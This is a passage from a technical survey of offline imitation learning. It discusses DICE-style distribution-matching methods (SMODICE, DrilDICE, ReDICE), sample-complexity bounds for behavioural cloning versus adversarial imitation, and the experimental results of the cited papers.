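DemoDICE needs the expert's actions, which a video of a person doing the task doesn't contain. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, match only the states. Their method, SMODICE, starts from the bound

D_KL(d^π(s)‖d^E(s)) ≤ E_{d^π}[log(d^D(s)/d^E(s))] + D_KL(d^π(s, a)‖d^D(s, a)).

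Here d^D describes only the larger dataset. The two sides differ by the mismatch between the learner's actions and the recorded ones in the states the learner visits. Minimising the right side therefore favours the data's usual actions, even where other actions would bring the learner's states closer to the expert's.

The rest of the method follows DemoDICE, with the reward log(d^E(s)/d^D(s)) computed from a discriminator that takes only states as input. The larger dataset includes actions, so the learner uses it to work out which actions to take.

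Ma and colleagues also allow other f-divergences in the penalty. Under the KL divergence, raising e from 0 to 5 multiplies a step's weight by 148. Under the χ² divergence, the weight is max(0, 1 + e), so the same change multiplies it by 6. Using χ² therefore makes a few steps less likely to dominate training.

Because only states matter, the expert can have a different body from the learner, as long as both share some description of the state, such as position in a maze. The expert data can even be a few pictures of the finished task. Ma and colleagues show that learning from such examples amounts to imitating an expert who can teleport to a successful state in one step.

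### Experiments with mixed data

The datasets in these tests contain a good deal of hidden expert behaviour. An example command on the DemoDICE code page, *imitation dice*, combines 100 expert trajectories with 500 random ones for Hopper. A hopper that acts randomly soon falls, and if its episodes average fewer than 200 steps, most of the recorded steps come from the expert.

Ma and colleagues followed DemoDICE's setup on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The expert data were one trajectory without actions. The larger set combined up to 200 expert trajectories with about a million random transitions, so at most about a sixth of its steps came from the expert. They trained each method for a million gradient steps with three seeds. SMODICE came close to the expert's score on all four tasks, and DemoDICE, which was also given the expert's actions, did about as well.

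These results show that both methods can find good trajectories among bad ones. They are weaker evidence about whether the methods can learn from data in which nobody does the task well, because the larger set contained 200 times as many expert trajectories as the labelled set.

The methods performed differently on two harder tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a U-shaped maze. The data included about 300,000 transitions from successful and failed attempts to reach the goal, plus a million random transitions. SMODICE beat behavioural cloning there and DemoDICE didn't. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has to move several kitchen objects, and each human recording covers only some of them. DemoDICE's performance quickly collapsed, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the KL divergence. SMODICE used χ² on both tasks but did better with KL on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so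 neither divergence is better on every task.

SMODICE also reached the expert's level on Ant when the demonstrator was an ant with shortened front legs. It made some progress when the demonstrator was a cheetah with a torso half as long, while two adapted online methods made none. In the tests with examples of success, it did best on all four tasks and was the only method that learned to operate the microwave.

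In one of those tests, Ma and colleagues plotted the weight SMODICE gave each recorded step and found that it was highest at the start of the correct path and fell along it. They interpret this as extra weight on early steps, where a mistake does more harm. Discounting may be a simpler explanation, since an occupancy measure gives later steps less weight, while a dataset counts all steps equally.

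### Missing states and wrong ratios

Reweighting only changes how much each recorded step counts, so it can't fill in steps missing from the data. The theory behind SMODICE therefore assumes that every state the expert visits appears in the larger dataset. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, adds that the data must cover each relevant group of travellers, destinations and times. For example, recordings of a road by day may not show how drivers use it at night.

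Gaps within trajectories cause a related failure. Suppose the data contain a step into a state s′ but no step out of it, and no episode starts there. In a task small enough to store in a table, lowering ν(s′) always lowers DemoDICE's objective, so ν(s′) falls without limit and the weight of the step into s′ goes to zero. If the data show no other step out of the state before s′, the step into that state loses its weight too, and so on back along the trajectory. A neural network softens this effect by treating similar states alike. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) points out that earlier DICE methods for incomplete trajectories dealt with gaps in the expert's recordings but not in the larger dataset.

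*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026) tries to remove both the coverage assumption and the bias from DemoDICE's penalty. Its method, ReDICE, compares mixtures of expert and imperfect data without changing the original imitation objective, which resembles the reasoning behind ValueDICE's replay mixing. ReDICE did better than earlier methods on robotics benchmarks and a real maritime navigation task, especially with little expert data. However, changing the objective cannot supply information about what happens after an action that is missing from all the recordings.

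The discriminator is another source of error. In SMODICE's tests, it compared one expert trajectory with more than a million other transitions. A discriminator that memorises this trajectory will give low ratios to the other expert trajectories in the larger set, which are the most useful to the learner. Under the KL divergence with a small α, an error of 2 in the log-ratio changes a step's weight by a factor of about 7, and the error propagates through ν to earlier states.

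### When the ratio is no longer an occupancy ratio

Exact DICE methods often do worse than other offline algorithms on large continuous tasks. Several later versions therefore use semi-gradient updates, which treat the next state's value ν(s′) as a fixed target, as Q-learning does. They also replace the starting states in the objective with states from the whole dataset. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Woosung Kim, JunHo Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that these updates solve a different problem from the one exact DICE methods solve.

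With the target fixed, training chooses ν(s) separately in each state. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

Σ_a π^D(a|s) w(s, a) = 1 for every state s,

where π^D is the policy that produced the data. The weights are then ratios of action probabilities, π(a|s)/π^D(a|s). They correct the actions in each state but not how often the policy visits the state, and they generally violate the flow condition.

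The three-state task shows the difference. Suppose the data come from the memoryless looper, the learned policy is the expert's, and γ = 0.9.

| State and action | Share of data | Occupancy ratio | Action-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, go to s2 | 0.181 | 0.55 | 1 |
| s2, back to s1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, go to goal | 0.0729 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Absorbing state | 0.6561 | 1.23 | 1 |

Both sets of weights give the right policy, because weighted cloning depends only on the relative weights of the actions within each state. But they give different estimates of the return. Under the hidden reward of 1 for entering the goal, the occupancy ratio gives 0.0729 × 1.23/0.1 = 0.9, which is correct. The other ratio gives 1.63, which is more than any policy can achieve.

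Woosung Kim and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with a limit on costs, where a wrong estimate makes the agent break the limit. Their method keeps the semi-gradient updates and solves a second problem to find how often the policy visits each state. An imitator that needs only a policy can skip this step, but it can't use the uncorrected weights to check how closely its occupancies match the expert's.

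An advantage of semi-gradient updates is that they give at least one action in every recorded state a positive weight, so weighted cloning can teach the policy something in each of those states. With true occupancy ratios, every action in a state can have a weight of zero, and the policy then learns nothing there.

### Demonstrations with skewed state coverage

Distribution matching also goes wrong if the demonstrations show the right actions but the wrong mix of states. A sensor might record more often in one room than another, or fail every summer. A matching method would then train the policy to favor the states where the sensor worked best.

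Non-expert data is a problem for cloning too, because Ross and Bagnell's bound on its loss requires states from the expert's own distribution. In the earlier cliff example, the clone stepped off with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 steps, for an expected loss of 10. If only one in 10,000 recorded states comes from that first step, the average error on the data is 0.00001, and the bound would wrongly limit the loss to 0.1.

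Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, prepare for the worst plausible mix of states. Their method, DrilDICE, solves

min_π max_d E_d[C_π(s)] − α D_f(d‖d^D),

where C_π(s) is the policy's cloning error in state s and d must satisfy the flow condition. Without that condition, the maximisation could put all its weight on one difficult state. With it, d has to be a distribution that some policy could produce. The solution has the same form as DemoDICE's, with the cloning error in place of the reward. A step gets a high weight if the clone makes mistakes there or in the states that follow.

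They first tested this in a grid world with four rooms. One room supplied 9% of the expert's original data, and they raised its share to 40%. On a scale where the expert scores 100, cloning averaged 88.5 over 50 runs, DemoDICE 89.7 and DrilDICE 95.0. On the worst quarter of episodes, the scores were 55.3, 59.6 and 80.2.

They then skewed expert recordings of three simulated robots in several ways. The table gives average scores over five runs for two of these skews. In the first, 90% of the data came from states near a chosen reference point, and in the second, most of it came from late in each episode. DR-BC is a robust method similar to DrilDICE but without the flow condition. The last two columns show DrilDICE with different divergences in its penalty.

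| Data | Robot | Cloning | DemoDICE | DR-BC | DrilDICE, soft TV | DrilDICE, soft χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near one point | Hopper | 11.2 | 15.0 | 27.4 | 36.4 | 28.3 |
| | Walker2d | 30.4 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 77.6 | 43.3 |
| | HalfCheetah | 15.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 22.3 | 7.3 |
| Mostly late steps | Hopper | 26.8 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| | Walker2d | 8.1 | 7.4 | 18.0 | 48.2 | 23.3 |
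| | HalfCheetah | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

With the soft TV divergence, a smoothed version of the total variation distance, DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of 18 tests that changed the mix of states or actions, and in 11 of 12 that changed the mix of time steps. Seo and colleagues credit the flow condition. The comparison with DR-BC supports this explanation, since DR-BC also uses total variation. But the choice of divergence matters about as much, since DrilDICE with soft χ² loses most of its lead over DR-BC on the data collected near one point. Seo and colleagues suspect that soft TV helps because its weights react more sharply to differences in long-term error.

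DemoDICE was designed to use imperfect data but had none in these tests, so its low scores don't show how it performs with such data. DrilDICE can correct for data that misrepresents how often the expert visits each state, but not for a demonstrator's mistakes, because it assumes that every recorded action is the expert's.

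## What theory says about demonstrations and interaction

Theorists count the expert demonstrations an imitation learner needs separately from the steps it takes in the environment, because a learner can often use more of one to reduce the other. They also distinguish three settings. An offline learner has only the demonstrations. An online learner can also act in the environment, but each step is counted. A learner that knows the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), can compute any policy's occupancy measure without taking a step. Results for this last setting show how much demonstrations help a matching method when it doesn't need to interact with the environment.

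Most of the results below are for episodes of exactly H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They bound the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. N is the number of demonstrated trajectories, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

### The Reset Cliff

The standard hard case for offline learners is a task called Reset Cliff, which *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes and credits to Rajaraman and colleagues. In every state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a new state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Any other action sends the agent over a cliff, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. One state is common, and each of the others has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so the recordings are likely to miss some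 of them.

Suppose there are 99 demonstrations, two actions and ten rare states, each with a probability of 1%. The expert's choice may differ from step to step, so a recording of a state at step 5 doesn't help at step 6. The chance that all 99 recordings miss a given rare state at a given step is 0.99^99, or 37%. At each step the learner therefore has a 3.7% chance of being in an unrecorded state, where it has to guess, and so a 1.85% chance of falling. On average it earns 0.96 less reward than the expert over 10 steps, and 3.46 less over 20. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss, for the same reason as in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

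No offline algorithm can avoid the guess, since the recordings contain nothing about the expert's action in a missing state. This gives a lower bound of order |S|H²/N, up to the maximum possible loss of H. Li and colleagues, in their critique of ValueDICE, quote the version for discounted tasks. For any offline algorithm there is a task on which the gap is at least of order

min{ 1/(1 − γ), |S| / ((1 − γ)² m) },

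where m is the number of state-action pairs drawn independently from the expert's occupancy measure. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the second term is a million divided by m, so the guarantee is empty until m exceeds about 10,000.

Behavioural cloning achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors, so it is nearly optimal in the worst case. Another offline method can still beat it on a particular task, but none can have a substantially better guarantee that holds for all tasks.

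The discounted bound grows with the square of the horizon, whereas Foster and colleagues proved linear growth for cloning with shared parameters. Much of the difference arises because the discounted bound counts state-action pairs and theirs counts trajectories. A trajectory with an effective length of 1/(1 − γ) contains about that many pairs, so if the pairs were independent, N trajectories would give a bound of |S|/((1 − γ)N), which is linear in the effective horizon. The episodic bound remains quadratic because the expert may follow a different rule at every step.

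### Deterministic dynamics

The loss in Reset Cliff depends on random transitions that keep putting the agent in new states. If both the transitions and the expert are deterministic, a clone can make mistakes only from a starting state that no demonstration covers, and then it loses at most H.

The probability of such a start is easy to bound. A state with starting probability p is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than 1/(eN). Adding up the states gives an expected gap of at most

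|S|H/(eN).

If m counts trajectories, this is of order |S|H/m, which has one fewer factor of H. With 100 states, 1,000 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, the expected loss is at most 37 out of 1,000, while the general bound for cloning does not rule out a loss of all 1,000. If every episode starts in the same state, a single demonstration is enough.

Li and colleagues compare Reset Cliff to the MuJoCo walking tasks, because in both a wrong action can lead to a bad state that the agent never leaves. They therefore suggest that cloning is optimal offline for those tasks. But the walking tasks lack Reset Cliff's random resets, so the deterministic bound seems to apply better to them, although a cloned policy can copy continuous torques only approximately.

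### Learning actions that no demonstration shows

A learner that knows the dynamics, or can practise, can avoid the guess. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step version of the cliff. The agent starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability. The expert's action leads to s1 or s2, again with equal probability, and the other action leads over the cliff. The two demonstrations both happen to start in s1. One then goes to s1 and the other to s2, so neither shows what to do in s2 at the first step.

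A clone guesses in s2. It starts there half the time and guesses wrong in half of those cases, losing the reward from both steps, so its expected loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Suppose a learner matches occupancies step by step, minimising the summed absolute differences between its own distribution and the recorded one. Let β be the probability that it takes the expert's action in s2 at the first step. The mismatch at that step is 1 whatever β is, because the demonstrations put no weight on s2 with either action. At the second step the mismatch is 1 − β, since a fall moves weight from s1 and s2 to the bottom of the cliff. The total, 2 − β, is smallest at β = 1, so the learner finds the expert's action in s2 from its effect on the next step, without having seen it demonstrated.

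This is where interaction can help, since offline ValueDICE lacks such guidance just as cloning does.

### A guarantee that doesn't grow with the horizon

Xu and colleagues extend the example to a general result for this matching method, which they call TV-AIL. Their theorem has strict conditions:

- The task is small enough to store in a table, and the learner knows the dynamics.
- States are either good or bad, and the agent can never leave the bad ones.
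- In a good state, the expert's action can lead to every other good state, and any other action leads to a bad one.
- Only the expert's action in a good state earns a reward.

Reset Cliff meets these conditions, so the theorem applies to the task on which offline methods do worst. The proof works backwards from the last step. If the learner acts like the expert at all later steps, any other action at the current step makes bad states more likely later, and the expert never visits those states. The best match therefore takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last, where the action can't affect any later state. All of the loss comes from the last step, and the gap is at most of order min{1, √(|S|/N)}.

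The table compares this with the bound for cloning, min{H, |S|H²/N}, for 100 states and 1,000 steps.

| Demonstrations | Bound for cloning | Bound for TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 trillion | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Cloning has the better bound only beyond |S|H⁴ demonstrations, the 100 trillion in the last row.

Earlier analyses could not explain good results from one demonstration. They bounded the gap by twice the error in estimating the expert's distribution. With one trajectory and 19 equally likely good states, that error is about 1.9 at every step, or 1,895 over 1,000 steps. The bound is then nearly four times the largest possible gap. In the experiment, TV-AIL's gap was 0.71.

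Xu and colleagues ran both methods with a single demonstration on that task and on Hopper. The table gives the average gaps.

| Steps per episode | Cloning, small task | TV-AIL, small task | Cloning, Hopper | TV-AIL, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9 | 0.69 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 498.9 | 0.70 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 998.9 | 0.71 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 1,998.9 | 0.71 | 6,241 | −32 |

The results on the small task match the theorem's prediction. Hopper shows the same pattern, but the theorem explains it less well, since one slightly wrong torque rarely makes the robot fall. The clone's result is also hard to reconcile with the ValueDICE critique, in which the same two lead researchers got regularised clones to perform close to the expert with one complete trajectory. Regularisation or subsampling may account for some of the gap on Hopper.

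Matching loses its advantage when actions don't affect where the agent goes. Xu and colleagues consider a task in which every state leads only to itself and only the expert's action earns a reward. Later steps then contain no information about earlier ones, and TV-AIL's gap can be as large as H√(|S|/N).

Distribution matching can err even in states the expert demonstrated. Suppose two starting states are equally likely, but four of ten demonstrations begin in the first and six in the second. A learner that takes the wrong action in the first state a fifth of the time matches the recorded frequencies as closely as the expert does. Behavioral cloning would make no mistake, because it has an example for each state.

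### Bounds that depend on randomness

TV-AIL's guarantee treats knowledge of the dynamics as free. The model-based algorithm of Li and colleagues, MB-AIL, has to learn them, so its guarantee covers both costs. It assumes that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and that the learner's candidate sets of reward functions and dynamics models, R and P, contain the true ones. To bring the gap below ε, MB-AIL needs roughly

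- σ_E² log|R| / ε² + log|R| / ε demonstrations
- (1 + σ²(d log|P| + log|R|)) / ε² practice episodes, plus terms of order 1/ε.

Here σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, σ² is the largest variance for any policy the learner might use, and d measures how hard the dynamics are to explore. Such bounds are called second-order because they include variances. Neither bound depends on H, except through logarithmic factors. If the expert and the dynamics are deterministic, the variances are zero and the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε.

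The corresponding bound for cloning contains log|Π|, where Π is the set of candidate policies. Matching therefore has the advantage when rewards are simpler to describe than policies. Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random, because a clone only needs to copy actions, while a matching method must estimate how often random events occur. For example, with ε = 0.01 and a return variance of 0.25, the largest possible, cloning needs about 100 log|Π| demonstrations and MB-AIL needs about 2,600 log|R|. Matching then needs fewer only if log|Π| is more than 26 times log|R|.

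Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds. On their hard task, any algorithm needs at least σ²/ε² demonstrations, so MB-AIL is within a factor of log|R| of the best possible. The lower bound on practice episodes contains a factor e^(−N), so it soon becomes trivial as demonstrations accumulate, and demonstrations might replace practice there.

The experiments used a neural version, with 64 demonstrations per task and three seeds. OPT-AIL is an earlier adversarial method with its own guarantee.

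| Task | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Expert | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 3,609 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 4,637 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 5,885 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

The saving in steps is clear on all three tasks. The comparison with cloning is less informative, because the clone's score of 343 on Humanoid from 64 demonstrations suggests it was poorly tuned. In an ablation, halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width lowered it to 705. This supports the idea that rewards are simpler than policies, at least on that task.

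### Faster rates from regularisation

In the general case, MB-AIL needs expert demonstrations and interaction in amounts that grow as 1/ε², so a tenfold smaller error takes a hundred times as much data. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces both amounts to 1/ε for a modified objective. Its algorithm penalises departures from a reference policy, with strength τ. It also penalises squared rewards on both the expert's and the learner's data, with strength α. LS-IQ uses this second penalty too.

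The penalties help because they make the objective curved. Near the optimum, an error in the solution changes the objective only in proportion to the error's square, so estimation errors matter less. With K practice episodes, the bound is of order 1/K + 1/N, even if the expert's policy is stochastic. The bound requires Bellman completeness, meaning that the set of candidate value functions must contain the result of applying the Bellman equation to any value estimate the algorithm might produce.

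This rate applies to the gap in the penalised objective, not the gap in return. Zhou and colleagues say so, and add that their result doesn't contradict the slower lower bounds for ordinary imitation. The bound also contains 1/τ and 1/α. If the penalties distort the return in proportion to their strength, an error of ε in the return would need τ and α of about ε, and the bound would go back to 1/ε². The paper's main text contains only theory, so it is hard to judge whether the faster rate matters at the penalty strengths people use.

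### Pretraining the reward

Orsini and colleagues found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy saves few environment steps. Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore pretrain the reward as well in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026). Their method, CoPT-AIL, sets the initial reward to log π_BC(a|s), the log-probability of the action under the cloned policy. They justify this choice with the reward-shaping argument behind CSIL. Unlike CSIL, CoPT-AIL then keeps training the reward adversarially.

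The theorem covers tabular tasks with |A| actions and exact Q-values. After K rounds, the gap is at most of order

C|S||A|H²/(KN) + √(|S||A|H²/N) + √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN)).

The first term comes from the initial reward, the second from the limited number of demonstrations, and the third from policy optimisation. C is the largest ratio of the clone's probability of being in a state to the expert's, across all states and steps. For example, if the expert falls off a cliff in one episode in 10,000 and the clone falls in half of its episodes, C is at least 5,000.

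Xu and colleagues' bound doesn't support their claim that the reward error is the dominant bottleneck when only the policy is pretrained. The algorithm uses the initial reward for only one update, so a random initial reward adds at most 2H/K to the gap. The policy term is larger than that unless N is greater than about |S||A|H²K/4. The theorem therefore shows that a pretrained reward can reduce the early error, but it doesn't explain a large or lasting gain in speed.

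The experiments are more persuasive. On eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with three seeds, CoPT-AIL always learned at least as fast as earlier methods, and on four tasks it came close to expert performance in far fewer steps. Pretraining the policy alone helped little and made training unstable on two tasks. With real networks, the first reward influences many updates, which may be why it matters more in practice than in the bound.

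### Asking the expert during practice

Interaction can also mean asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, as DAgger does. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study this kind, which none of the adversarial methods above has. They show that it reduces what the learner must be able to represent. Their starting point is an identity for the imitation gap:

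Σ_h E_{s∼d_h^π} [ Q_h^E(s, π^E) − Q_h^E(s, π) ],

where d_h^π is the learner's state distribution at step h and Q_h^E(s, π) is the expert's Q-function averaged over π's actions. Choosing actions that are as good as the expert's closes the gap, even if they are different actions.

The OVI algorithm learns the policy for one step of the episode at a time. It runs the policy learned so far up to step h and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches. It then alternates between finding the candidate value function that scores the expert's actions highest relative to the learner's and shifting the policy towards actions with high values. The candidates need only include the expert's value function. The number of expert queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with H⁵/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. If the set of candidates is convex, the dependence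 on ε improves to 1/ε².

Offline learners can't use the same shortcut. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks where every offline algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to |S|/ε, even though there are only two candidate value functions. A learner that knows the reward knows which states are valuable but not which actions lead to them, so even if it can practise and ask questions, the number of rounds it needs also grows as |S|/ε. This is consistent with MB-AIL's bound on the amount of practice, which depends on the set of possible dynamics as well as on the rewards.

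In four simulated control tasks with 50 seeds, the expert's network had 64 units per layer and the learners' had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on every task. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still did well with two units per layer. In another test with many equally good actions, OVI reached the expert's return even though its distribution of trajectories got no closer to the expert's. Distribution matching is therefore sufficient for a good return but not necessary.

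### How far the theorems reach

None of these guarantees covers DAC, ValueDICE or IQ-Learn as people run them. The theorems for TV-AIL and CoPT-AIL apply to tabular problems. MB-AIL's theorem allows neural networks in principle, but it assumes the algorithm can find the best policy over every plausible model, which the experimental version only approximates with several learned models. OVI's theorem is for a separate policy at each step, but the experiments used one policy for all steps.

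Zhou and colleagues' algorithm is the closest to off-policy practice. Like DAC, it fits its value function to all past transitions and recomputes their rewards. But it solves each fitting problem exactly, adds an exploration bonus, and returns a policy chosen at random from all its past policies. Chen and colleagues' convergence proof for replay data is also limited, since it covers only the tabular case and, in effect, only recent data.

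Fixed horizons also remove reward bias from the analysis. In TV-AIL's theorem, an agent that falls stays in a bad state until step H, and the mismatch there counts at every remaining step. DAC's absorbing-state wrapper has the same effect, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a program that stops the episode at the fall without such a wrapper. CoPT-AIL has a similar gap between theorem and use. With discrete actions, its initial reward log π_BC is never positive, so it would begin training with a termination bias in a task that the agent can end early, unless an absorbing state is added.
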